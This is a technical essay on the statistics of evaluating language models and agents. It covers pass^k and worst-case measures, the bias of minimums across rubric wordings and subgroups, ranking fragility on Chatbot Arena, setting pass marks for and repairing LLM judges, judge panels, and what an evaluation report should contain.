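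Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k. It is the counterpart of an older measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With five successes in six attempts, pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Raising the success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and that shortcut is too high on average. The formula also assumes that the attempts are interchangeable, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes is valid only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. If an agent cancels a booking on its first attempt, the tester has to restore the booking before the second.

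When answers receive graded scores, the equivalent measure is the worst of k. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applies it to 60 medical cases, each of which the model answers ten times. For each case, the tester draws k of the ten scores at random and keeps the lowest, then averages these lowest scores over all the cases. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, also has a worst-case measure. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that performance drops by a third on that measure. The size of such a drop depends on k, so a report has to state k along with the drop.

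*Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) uses the same calculation on 74 dental cases and calls the result a "safety floor". The lowest of ten scores is not a true floor, because an eleventh answer has a one-in-eleven chance of scoring below all ten, assuming no ties. Repeated runs also show only how much the answers vary when the same input is repeated. *CARM* (2026), a paper on training language models, warns against reading the worst of k as robustness to unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

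### How the same average can hide different behaviour

Suppose three agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, and its attempts are independent. Agent B always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent C always succeeds on 80% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 20%.

| Consecutive attempts | Agent A: all succeed | Agent B: all succeed | Agent C: all succeed |
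|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 85% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% | 81% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% | 80% |

A business could deploy agent B safely if it identified the tasks that B can't do and gave them to people. It couldn't do the same with agent A, which might fail at any task.

Real models usually fall between A and B. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt and about 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been 2%. A small model in *CARM* solved 70.4% of competition mathematics problems on one attempt, and its worst-of-16 score was 44.4%, where the same assumptions would have given 0.4%. A tester therefore can't calculate pass^k from the average score and has to run each item repeatedly.

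The number of repetitions needed depends on how rare the failures are. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three runs of each prompt with 100, and reports that estimated failure rates settle after roughly 20 to 50 runs. That many runs may be enough to estimate the rate of a common failure, but they can miss a rare one. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a particular request 2% of the time, three runs will all be safe 94% of the time, and 50 runs will all be safe 36% of the time.

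### Why a raw minimum is too pessimistic

The scores from the company's five rubric wordings average 95.3%, and the lowest is 93.6%. When scores differ, the lowest is always below the average, so this gap alone doesn't show that the lowest-scoring wording is unusually strict.

The standard deviation of the five scores is 1.11 points. The lowest of five random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which here would be 94.0%. The company's lowest score is 1.51 standard deviations below the mean, and in random samples of five, the lowest value is at least that far below the sample's own mean about 18% of the time. The company therefore has little evidence that the last wording differs from the others. It also cannot tell from one run of each wording whether the scores differ because of the wordings or because the judge is inconsistent.

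The expected minimum also falls as the tester tries more wordings. The table assumes that the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

| Wordings tried | Expected distance of the lowest below the mean | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 SD | 94.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 SD | 94.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 SD | 93.6% |
| 20 | 1.87 SD | 93.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 SD | 92.5% |

A company that tests 100 wordings will usually report a lower worst-case score than a competitor that tests two, even if their chatbots are equally safe. Publishing the best of several configurations has the opposite effect and inflates a developer's score.

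Several precautions make a minimum more trustworthy:

- **Fix the set in advance.** Everyone who reports the score uses the same wordings and the same number of repetitions, so that nobody gains by testing less.
- **Confirm the minimum on fresh repetitions.** The company grades the answers several more times under the lowest-scoring wording and reports only the new results. If bad luck contributed to the 93.6%, the new average will probably be higher. It is a fair estimate for that wording, although another wording may really be the strictest.
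- **Give a confidence bound.** To claim that all five wordings score above 95%, the company needs a one-sided 95% lower bound above that level for each of them. To claim that at least one wording scores below 95%, it should use 99% bounds, because five wordings give five chances of a false alarm.
- **Publish the mean beside the minimum.** Readers can then see whether a low minimum reflects generally poor performance or one unusual condition.

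A low percentile, unlike the lowest score, is a target that stays the same however many wordings the tester tries. The tenth percentile, for example, is the score that one wording in ten falls below. Five wordings are too few to estimate it, because there is only a 41% chance that any of them scores below the true tenth percentile. With 29 wordings drawn at random, the chance rises to 95%, so the lowest of the 29 scores can serve as a cautious estimate.

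### Small subgroups produce extreme scores

Worst-subgroup accuracy also tends to fall as a benchmark is divided into more groups, because each group has fewer items and its score varies more by chance. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time for every kind of user, and its developer tests it on 5,000 requests. If the developer divides these into ten equal groups, the lowest group will score about 88% on average. With 100 groups of 50 requests, the lowest will average about 78%.

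Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this affects all the common summaries of subgroup differences they examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups. They also tested bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, the usual 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero.

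Lum and colleagues subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance between groups, to remove the part that sampling error would produce. A second correction allows for the extra noise that resampling adds. In the simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true value 93% to 99.7% of the time. When they applied the method to a model that predicts people's incomes, a seemingly clear difference between racial groups in how often it detected high earners was no longer statistically significant.

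The correction measures how much the groups differ overall, so it doesn't identify the worst one. A tester who finds real variation should collect more items for the lowest-scoring groups and test them again. Dropping small groups would also make the lowest score more stable, but Lum and colleagues point out that it could exclude people who are already marginalized.

### *Humanity's First Exam*

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on simple tasks, using both repeated attempts and varied wordings. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts are grouped into 136 families. Each family has an original and three variants that change names, clause order or visual details but keep the same kind of task. Eighteen models attempted every prompt six times. The strictest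 measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right when it tries each of a family's four prompts four times.

The table shows the top five models and, for comparison, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column gives the 16-attempt score that would result if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one prompt | All 16 attempts in a family | All 16 if independent |
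|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt and averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. On average across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts, so repeating only the original prompt would have missed many of the problems.

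The strict measure also separated the models more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single attempt and by 29.4 points when all 16 attempts had to succeed. The margin of error on that lead grew less, from about 3 points to about 9, assuming the two models' errors are independent.

The 86% figure comes from a benchmark built partly by searching for inputs that models fail, so it does not estimate how consistently models handle ordinary simple requests. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they selected the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so the selection did not target those models' own mistakes, but it still favoured tasks that models in general tend to fail.

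The comparison with people is also incomplete, because nobody measured how often one person would answer every prompt in a family correctly four times. Individual human raters, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, which is below the top models' scores on one attempt. Kelly and colleagues attribute the raters' errors to slips.

Requiring 16 successes also magnifies grading errors. A judge that wrongly rejects 0.3% of correct answers at random lowers a perfect model's score by only 0.3 points on a single attempt, but by 4.7 points when all 16 must succeed. Kelly and colleagues had a second model check the failures recorded by the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second model considered about 3% of the wrong answers potentially correct, or 0.3% of all attempts. The actual effect is probably smaller than 4.7 points, because disputed verdicts tend to recur on the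 same prompts. Counting refusals as failures also lowered Claude Opus 5.5's 16-attempt score by 4.4 points, although it refused on only 1.6% of attempts.

### Consistency and severity in AI agents

Agents can fail in more ways than chatbots, and some failures do lasting damage. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 web browsing and file-handling tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The Princeton researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They ran each task five times and also tried five paraphrases, simulated software faults and changes in data formats.

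Their measure of consistency is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task contributes 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that fails every time also gets 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Five runs also make erratic agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero but will average 0.2.

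Even with this upward bias, consistency was modest for all the models. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and how well agents predict their own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA. Most agents coped well with simulated faults, but the effect of rewording the instructions varied widely between models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent scaffold for each benchmark, so other scaffolds might produce a different pattern.

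Ashury-Tahan and colleagues expected consistency to improve along with performance. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability must be measured separately unless accuracy is 100%, and that agents remain far from that on realistic tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe the other 1%. But their separate safety score is also partly an average. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations, with low-severity violations weighted 0.25 and high-severity ones 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation on 4%. The researchers also publish a breakdown of violations by severity, which is more useful for judging the worst case.

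Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity alongside average performance. NIST's draft already acknowledged that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

### Two votes out of 57,477

A worst case can also come from searching the data for the results that matter most. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, did this for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

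chance that model i beats model j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of i − score of j)).

The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores exactly. Removing two of 57,477 votes, or 0.0035%, changed which model ranked first. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. On MT-Bench, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%.

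The paper is inconsistent about which of two GPT-4 versions originally led Chatbot Arena. The two removed votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models. Removing them could only have helped that version, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have been first. The reversal is certain because Huang and colleagues recalculated the ranking without those votes. However, their search can miss smaller sets of votes that would change the ranking, so a leaderboard that passes the test may still be fragile.

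The result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. If one model beats another by 501 votes to 499, removing three of its wins reverses the order, but a two-vote lead in 1,000 is not good evidence that it is better. The result is also less alarming than it sounds because removing votes at random would be very unlikely to pick the two votes in question. The data are from the GPT-4 era, so they don't show how close today's leaders are.

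Comparing the percentage of votes removed can be misleading when leaderboards differ in size. In a direct contest between two models with 57,477 votes, removing about 0.8% of the votes erases a lead that is just statistically significant. With 3,355 votes, it takes about 3.4%. Size alone therefore makes the larger leaderboard look about four times as fragile, but the observed percentages differ by a factor of nearly 800. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it has expert voters and carefully designed questions. They also found that rankings were easier to reverse when scores were close.

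### When to use the worst case and when to use the average

An average is appropriate when harms add up and no single failure is disastrous. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 1% contain a minor error, users will see about 100 errors a day, whether the errors occur on the same questions or different ones. An average is also often enough when a person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

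When one failure spoils the whole job, pass^k is a better guide, with k set to the number of successes the job needs. An agent that processes eight similar invoices in a row needs eight successes, so its average on single invoices may greatly overstate how often it completes the batch. If the invoices differ, the tester should run whole batches instead of repeating one invoice.

The risk from attackers has to be calculated differently, because an attacker needs only one success. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer on 1% of independent attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. For harmful behaviour, the worst case is the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts, not the chance that all k are harmful. Attackers can also search for better wordings, so a model's lowest score across a few ordinary paraphrases is weak evidence that it will withstand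 them.

Whether to emphasise the average or the minimum depends on why the scores vary. The chatbot's 500 answers are identical under all five of the company's rubric wordings, so the range from 93.6% to 96.4% reflects uncertainty about the grading, not changes in the chatbot's behaviour. If the wordings are equally reasonable, the average of 95.3% is the better estimate of the score, and the minimum shows how much a different choice of rubric could matter. If the scores instead varied with users' language, the quality of the answers would differ, and the average would overstate it for people who use the lowest-scoring language.

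## Setting pass marks and repairing an evaluator that misses them

The company's judge detects 60% of planted violations and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. Whether those rates are good enough depends on what the company will use the score to decide. A pass mark is a value, set before the test, that the evaluator must reach. The company can derive it from the release rule.

### Working back from the decision

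The company starts with the smallest error in the final score that would matter. Suppose it can tolerate an error of up to one percentage point in the share of safe answers, or five answers in 500. A chatbot exactly at the 95% threshold gives 25 unsafe answers and 475 safe ones. If the judge may miss at most five of the 25, it needs a detection rate of at least 80%. If it may wrongly flag at most five of the 475, its false-alarm rate can be no higher than about 1%. The company's judge barely meets the false-alarm limit and falls well short of the required detection rate. Missed violations and false alarms partly cancel in the total, but the company shouldn't rely on that, because the balance changes with the share of unsafe answers.

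The test gives only an estimate of the detection rate, so the pass mark needs a margin. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) describes rules of this kind for approving factory processes:

accept if estimate ≥ threshold + k × standard error.

The costs of the two mistakes determine k. Suppose accepting a bad judge would cost the company nine times as much as rejecting a good one. Accepting a judge is worthwhile only if it is at least 90% likely to be good enough, which makes k about 1.28. With 100 planted violations, the standard error at a detection rate of 80% is 4 points, so the judge must detect about 85% of them to pass. With 400 violations, about 83% is enough.

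A pass mark for the chatbot's own score also depends on how well the benchmark predicts performance in use. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) calculates the minimum benchmark gain for releasing a change to an AI system. To keep harmful changes below 5% of those released, the minimum is 2.35 points when the benchmark explains 90% of the variation in real effects. When the benchmark explains only 30%, the minimum rises to 6.28 points, and just 0.5% of changes are released.

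### Where 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 come from

Many teams copy a conventional figure instead. For reliability coefficients, the usual source is a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) checked the book and found that Nunnally's advice depended on the purpose of the measurement. The last two columns below convert each value to measurement error, in multiples of the standard deviation (SD) of the scores.

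| Reliability | Purpose for which Nunnally suggested it | Standard error of measurement | Gap between two scores that exceeds random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Early research, to save time and effort | 0.55 SD | 1.52 SD |
| 0.80 | Basic research | 0.45 SD | 1.24 SD |
| 0.90 | Minimum for important decisions about individual scores | 0.32 SD | 0.88 SD |
| 0.95 | Desirable for such decisions | 0.22 SD | 0.62 SD |

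Lance and colleagues then searched 11 journals of organizational research from 2000 to 2004. Forty articles cited the book for a cutoff of 0.70, but only four did so in connection with early research or the development of a new scale. Conventions for test-retest studies also conflict. *We need to talk about reliability* (Matheson, 2019) lists one that rates a coefficient of 0.65 as "good" and another that rates it as "poor to moderate".

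The reasons behind the figures may not apply to an AI evaluator either. Nunnally thought that raising reliability much beyond 0.80 was often a waste of money in basic research, because it has little effect on correlations. *A standard for test reliability in group research* points out that this depends on what the improvement costs, which varies between fields. Lengthening a psychological test takes people's time, whereas Messing bought 50,760 gradings for about $12. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls the 0.80 and 0.90 rules misguided for precise measurement of individuals and recommends looking at the standard error of measurement. As Zhu showed, a coefficient also depends on how much the graded answers differ in quality.

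*Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of LLM judges, takes one pass mark from a convention and another from measured human agreement. A judge must first reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, because a published convention labels such correlations "very strong". Its average kappa with people must then be within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. The second mark is at least based on the same task, although agreeing as well as people do may still not be enough for some decisions.

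### Pilot, simulation and freezing

A pass mark derived from the decision may be higher than any available judge can reach, or the planned test may be too small to separate good judges from bad ones. Zhu and Zhang, whose judges never reached the marks set for them, recommend measuring first and setting the mark afterwards.

The pilot is a small run that shows how much the verdicts vary and how far apart the answers are in quality. Zhu and Zhang estimate that about a thousand calls, roughly 2% of the number they made, would have shown that neither of their pass marks could be met. The tester then uses the pilot data to simulate the gate, the complete test with its pass mark. Zhu and Zhang suggest that the gate should pass a healthy evaluator at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. If it meets both conditions, the tester freezes it.

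Suppose the company wants its judge to repeat at least 90% of its verdicts. It considers a true agreement rate of 95% good and 85% too low. For a test this simple, the binomial distribution directly gives the judge's chance of passing.

| Items regraded | Matches needed | Passes if true agreement is 95% | Passes if 90% | Passes if 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 96% | 62% | 22% |
| 100 | 90 | 99% | 58% | 10% |
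| 200 | 180 | Over 99% | 56% | 3% |

With 50 items, the gate passes more than a fifth of the judges it should stop. A hundred items are just enough to meet both conditions, and 200 leave a comfortable margin. The calculation treats the items as independent, so a benchmark with several answers to each question needs more items. The result for a judge exactly at the pass mark stays unpredictable however many items are used.

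If the pilot shows that the best available judge repeats only 85% of its verdicts, the company shouldn't lower the mark to 80% so that the judge passes, because the decision still requires the same precision. The company can instead repair the judge, use human judges, or make a decision that tolerates more error. It has a good reason to lower the mark only if the original mark was stricter than the decision required, for example if it demanded identical rankings of ten answers when only the top answer would be used.

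Freezing means writing down everything that could later change the result: the statistic, the number of items and runs, how to treat unreadable replies, and the pass mark. For rankings, Zhu and Zhang also advise setting a minimum quality gap beforehand and excluding pairs of answers with a smaller gap, because the judge can't reliably rank them.

### Matching the repair to the fault

Repetition fixes random error. If a judge gives the correct verdict on an answer with probability p, independently each time, the majority of five verdicts is correct with probability

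p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

This is 0.94 at p = 0.8 but 0.06 at p = 0.2, so voting makes a judge that is usually wrong even more likely to be wrong.

A judge will usually have answers of both kinds. Suppose p is 0.8 for 90 answers and 0.2 for another ten. A single round of verdicts is 74% accurate on average, and majorities of five are 85% accurate. More votes will bring accuracy closer to 90% but never above it. Majorities of five also raise test-retest agreement from 68% to 89% for both groups, so a company that looked only at repeatability would think voting had worked equally well on all the answers.

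Zhu and Zhang simulated this repair for their rankings of ten solutions. Two rankings from one call each matched exactly about 80% of the time. Two combined rankings matched 94% of the time with three calls each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. The simulation used the noise of one provider's service, so other users would need to run their own pilot. Combining calls is legitimate only if the tester fixes the number of calls and the method of combining them in advance.

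Averaging more verdicts cannot rank answers that are equally good. In another simulation, based on their first campaign, Zhu and Zhang replaced each probability reading with up to 500 yes-or-no verdicts. The typical rank correlation between repeats rose from 0.33 with eight verdicts to 0.57 with 500, which would have taken 748,000 calls. None of the 500 simulated repeats at any sample size reached the required 0.90. A third of the groups contained exact ties.

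Averaging the results from both orders cancels out position effects. Zhu and Zhang applied the same idea to a related fault. Their first judge output "A" or "B", and its estimates depended on which letter meant "correct", so they asked every question twice, swapping the letters' meanings the second time.

For a judge that is consistently too lenient or too strict, the company can correct the total with the error rates from its sensitivity test:

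true unsafe share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The judge flagged 4% of the answers, so the corrected share is (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), or about 5.1%. The chatbot's safety score falls from 96% to 94.9%, just below the release threshold. But the 1% false-alarm rate came from only 200 safe answers, and its confidence interval ran from 0.3% to 3.6%. The ends of that interval give corrected scores of 93.8% and 99.3%. To make the correction useful, the company needs many more labelled safe answers and planted violations that resemble natural ones. Even then, the correction won't show which answers the judge got wrong.

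### Panels of judges and shared errors

A panel of different models can correct its members' mistakes only if they make different ones. Statisticians summarize the overlap as an effective number of judges:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors),

where k is the actual number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones.

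The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli also tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes, but the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

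Panels can still be useful. Without reference labels, a company can't tell which judge is best and might pick the weakest of the nine, which was right only 64.4% of the time. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous enough that the human labellers disagreed, so some of the errors the judges shared may be defensible readings.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from RewardBench. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The error correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one averaged 0.07. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised the equivalent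 number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

More independent panels did not always give better verdicts, because the smaller models were also less accurate. On RewardBench, the mixed panel of 11 scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone. On a set of safety comparisons, where the leading models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3% to 68.0%. A team with some reference labels should therefore compare the accuracy of candidate panels as well as their effective size.

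Shared errors also affect significance tests. Hossain and colleagues took samples of 100 comparisons with ten votes on each. They found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated the votes as 1,000 independent observations, but in only 52% when they counted each comparison once.

Another option is to choose different judges for each item. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained programs to predict which of ten judges would agree with human experts on a text, based on features such as its length and topic. Agreement with the experts was highest with about five to eight judges per item. The method needs expert marks for training, so it suits teams that will grade a lot of similar material.

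### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

If people can check only some of the verdicts, the company has to decide which ones. Disagreement within a panel is one signal, but it misses errors that the judges share. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (October 2026), Ba, Mancenido and Pan combine disagreement with other evidence into a risk score for each verdict. They use a statistical model to separate the effects of the item, the judge and the grading conditions, then calculate from it how evenly the panel's preference is split, how poorly each judge's confidence fits the other judges' responses, and how much the verdict depends on the order of the answers or the wording of the rubric.

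They turn each signal into a percentile by comparing it with a set of unlabelled items, then calculate

risk = 1 − [(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)]^(1/3),

where a, b and c are the three percentiles, written as fractions. An item with percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754 has a risk of 0.79. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, the panel was unanimous and wrong. Its risk was 0.97, because swapping the answers had an unusually large effect.

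Ba and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks, with panels of 5 to 17 judges. They fitted the model on half the items, used 30% to set the percentiles, and kept 20% for testing. The table shows the panel majority's error rate across all test items and across the half with the lowest risk. For comparison, the last column shows the error rate when that half is chosen using only how evenly the judges' average probability is split.

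| Benchmark | All items | Lowest-risk half | Lowest-risk half, simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from setting aside doubtful items, and the simpler measure achieves much of it. The full score did better on every benchmark, though LLMEval² had only 40 test items. Low risk is only relative, since nearly a fifth of the "safest" verdicts on Chatbot Arena were still wrong. The method also requires a team to obtain the probabilities that judges assign to their verdicts.

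Conformal prediction replaces a judge's single score with a set of scores guaranteed to contain the human score at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gupta and Kumar (2026) applied it to four judges that rated 240 human-scored news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In each of 20 random splits, they used half the summaries to calibrate the sets and the other half to test them.

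Suppose a judge scores 120 calibration summaries, matching the human score on 70, missing by one point on 42 and by two points on eight. The method sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the 109th (0.9 × 121, rounded up), which is one point. It then replaces each new score with the set of scores within one point of it. A 3 becomes {2, 3, 4}, and a 5, the top of the scale, becomes {4, 5}.

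The sets contained the human score at least 90% of the time for every judge and criterion. For relevance, they averaged about three of the five possible scores. For fluency and consistency, they averaged about 4.9, so the judge's score barely narrowed down the human score.

Gupta and Kumar also propose using the sets to decide which items people should check. They would accept a score whose set has at most two values and consider human review when the set contains all five. Across all judges and criteria, wider sets went with larger errors (rank correlation 0.576). But within a single criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. It is weak there because the method uses one error limit for all the summaries that a judge grades on a criterion, so only the judge's score can change the set's width. In the example above, the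 rule would accept every 1 and every 5, however difficult the summary was. The 90% rate is also an average over items like those in the calibration data and can be lower for hard ones.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) controls the error rate among accepted verdicts, which is closer to what the company needs. When the judge is uncertain about an item, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the item to a person. The method sets the uncertainty cutoff so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Whichever method the company uses, people still have to check a random sample of the accepted verdicts.

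### Testing the repaired evaluator

Changing the instruction, adding votes or replacing a judge creates a new configuration, so the old test results no longer apply. A repair can also expose or cause a different fault. After Zhu and Zhang dealt with the effect of the letters, their judge failed the test of repeated rankings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), scores fell after two of three judge upgrades and rose after the third, even though repeated gradings agreed closely, with weighted kappas of 0.86 to 0.93. The company therefore has to rerun every test, including those the old configuration passed.

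It also needs fresh items. Suppose the company writes ten new instructions for its judge, and each has a true agreement of 85%, which gives it a 22% chance of passing the 50-item gate. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Testing all ten on the same items would make their results more alike and lower that figure somewhat, but any that passed would still have done so by luck. Each would again have a 22% chance of passing on 50 new items.

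Even with fresh items each time, repeated attempts make an inadequate judge more likely to pass. In three attempts at the 50-item gate, it has a 52% chance of passing at least once. With 200 items per attempt, the chance is about 8%. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts when it freezes the gate, and count the failed ones.

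## What the published report must contain

Outsiders need enough detail to run the benchmark again, and they need the judge's own test results to decide how far to rely on its scores. A customer who reads only that a chatbot scored 96% can't tell whether the judge passed those tests on the first attempt or the tenth. The table lists what the company should publish and the misreading each item prevents.

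| What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Full configuration of the tested model and the judge: versions, prompts, rubric, settings, answer parser and serving system | Expecting another team's run of "the same" benchmark to give the same score |
| Date of every run, and how exactly the team could identify each model, from a bare name to its own copy of the weights | Assuming that the score describes whatever model has that name today |
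| Verdict on each item | Assuming that two models with equal scores fail on the same requests |
| Number of unreadable replies, refusals and errors, and how the team counted them | Assuming that the percentage covers every item |
| Repeat agreement, with all the counts behind it | Mistaking a stable total for stable verdicts |
| Results of each invariance test | Mistaking a repeatable judge for an unbiased one |
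| Results of each sensitivity test, by type and size of error | Assuming that a steady score means steady quality |
| Detection and false-alarm rates, with the number and source of the reference labels | Reading "96% graded safe" as "96% safe" |
| Mean score beside the worst case, with the name of the worst condition and the number tried | Expecting average performance everywhere, or comparing a minimum over 100 wordings with a minimum over two |
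| Margin of error, and the sources of error it includes | Treating sampling error as the only uncertainty |
| Pass marks, the date the team fixed them, and the number of attempts | Mistaking a mark chosen after the results for one chosen before |

The rule for unreadable replies can change whether the chatbot passes. Suppose the parser can't read the judge's verdict on ten of the 500 answers, and the judge grades 474 of the other 490 as safe. The chatbot passes with 96.7% if the company drops those ten, but fails with 94.8% if it counts them as unsafe.

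Besides the "96% safe" figure, a full account of the company's own results would include the drop to 93.6% under one wording of the rubric, and the range of 93.8% to 99.3% after correcting for the judge's errors. A customer could then see that the evidence doesn't settle whether the chatbot meets the 95% rule.

### What official guidance asks for

The main American guidance, which is voluntary, is NIST's January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST took comments until 31 March and appears not to have published a final version by early December. NIST's November announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about a separate draft on studies of how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

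According to a comment that Princeton University researchers sent to NIST, the January draft lists the number of trials per item as a setting to choose, mainly by weighing cost against uncertainty. The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses for prompts, and warns that prompt format and similar factors "may introduce random or systematic variations" that the statistical analysis may not include. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results alongside totals. The researchers wanted firmer rules, and asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, recommend systematic rewording of prompts, and have evaluators report how much the result on each task varies between runs. A report should also state whether a margin of error applies to the benchmark's own questions or to the wider set of similar ones, a distinction that NIST draws in its separate statistical guidance.

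The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its guide in July 2026 to complement the NIST draft. The network advises independent evaluators, most of whom will use existing benchmarks, to run several trials of each item and record how many they ran. They should check an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and may also use several judges or rubrics and measure how well these agree. They should keep complete logs for the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings.

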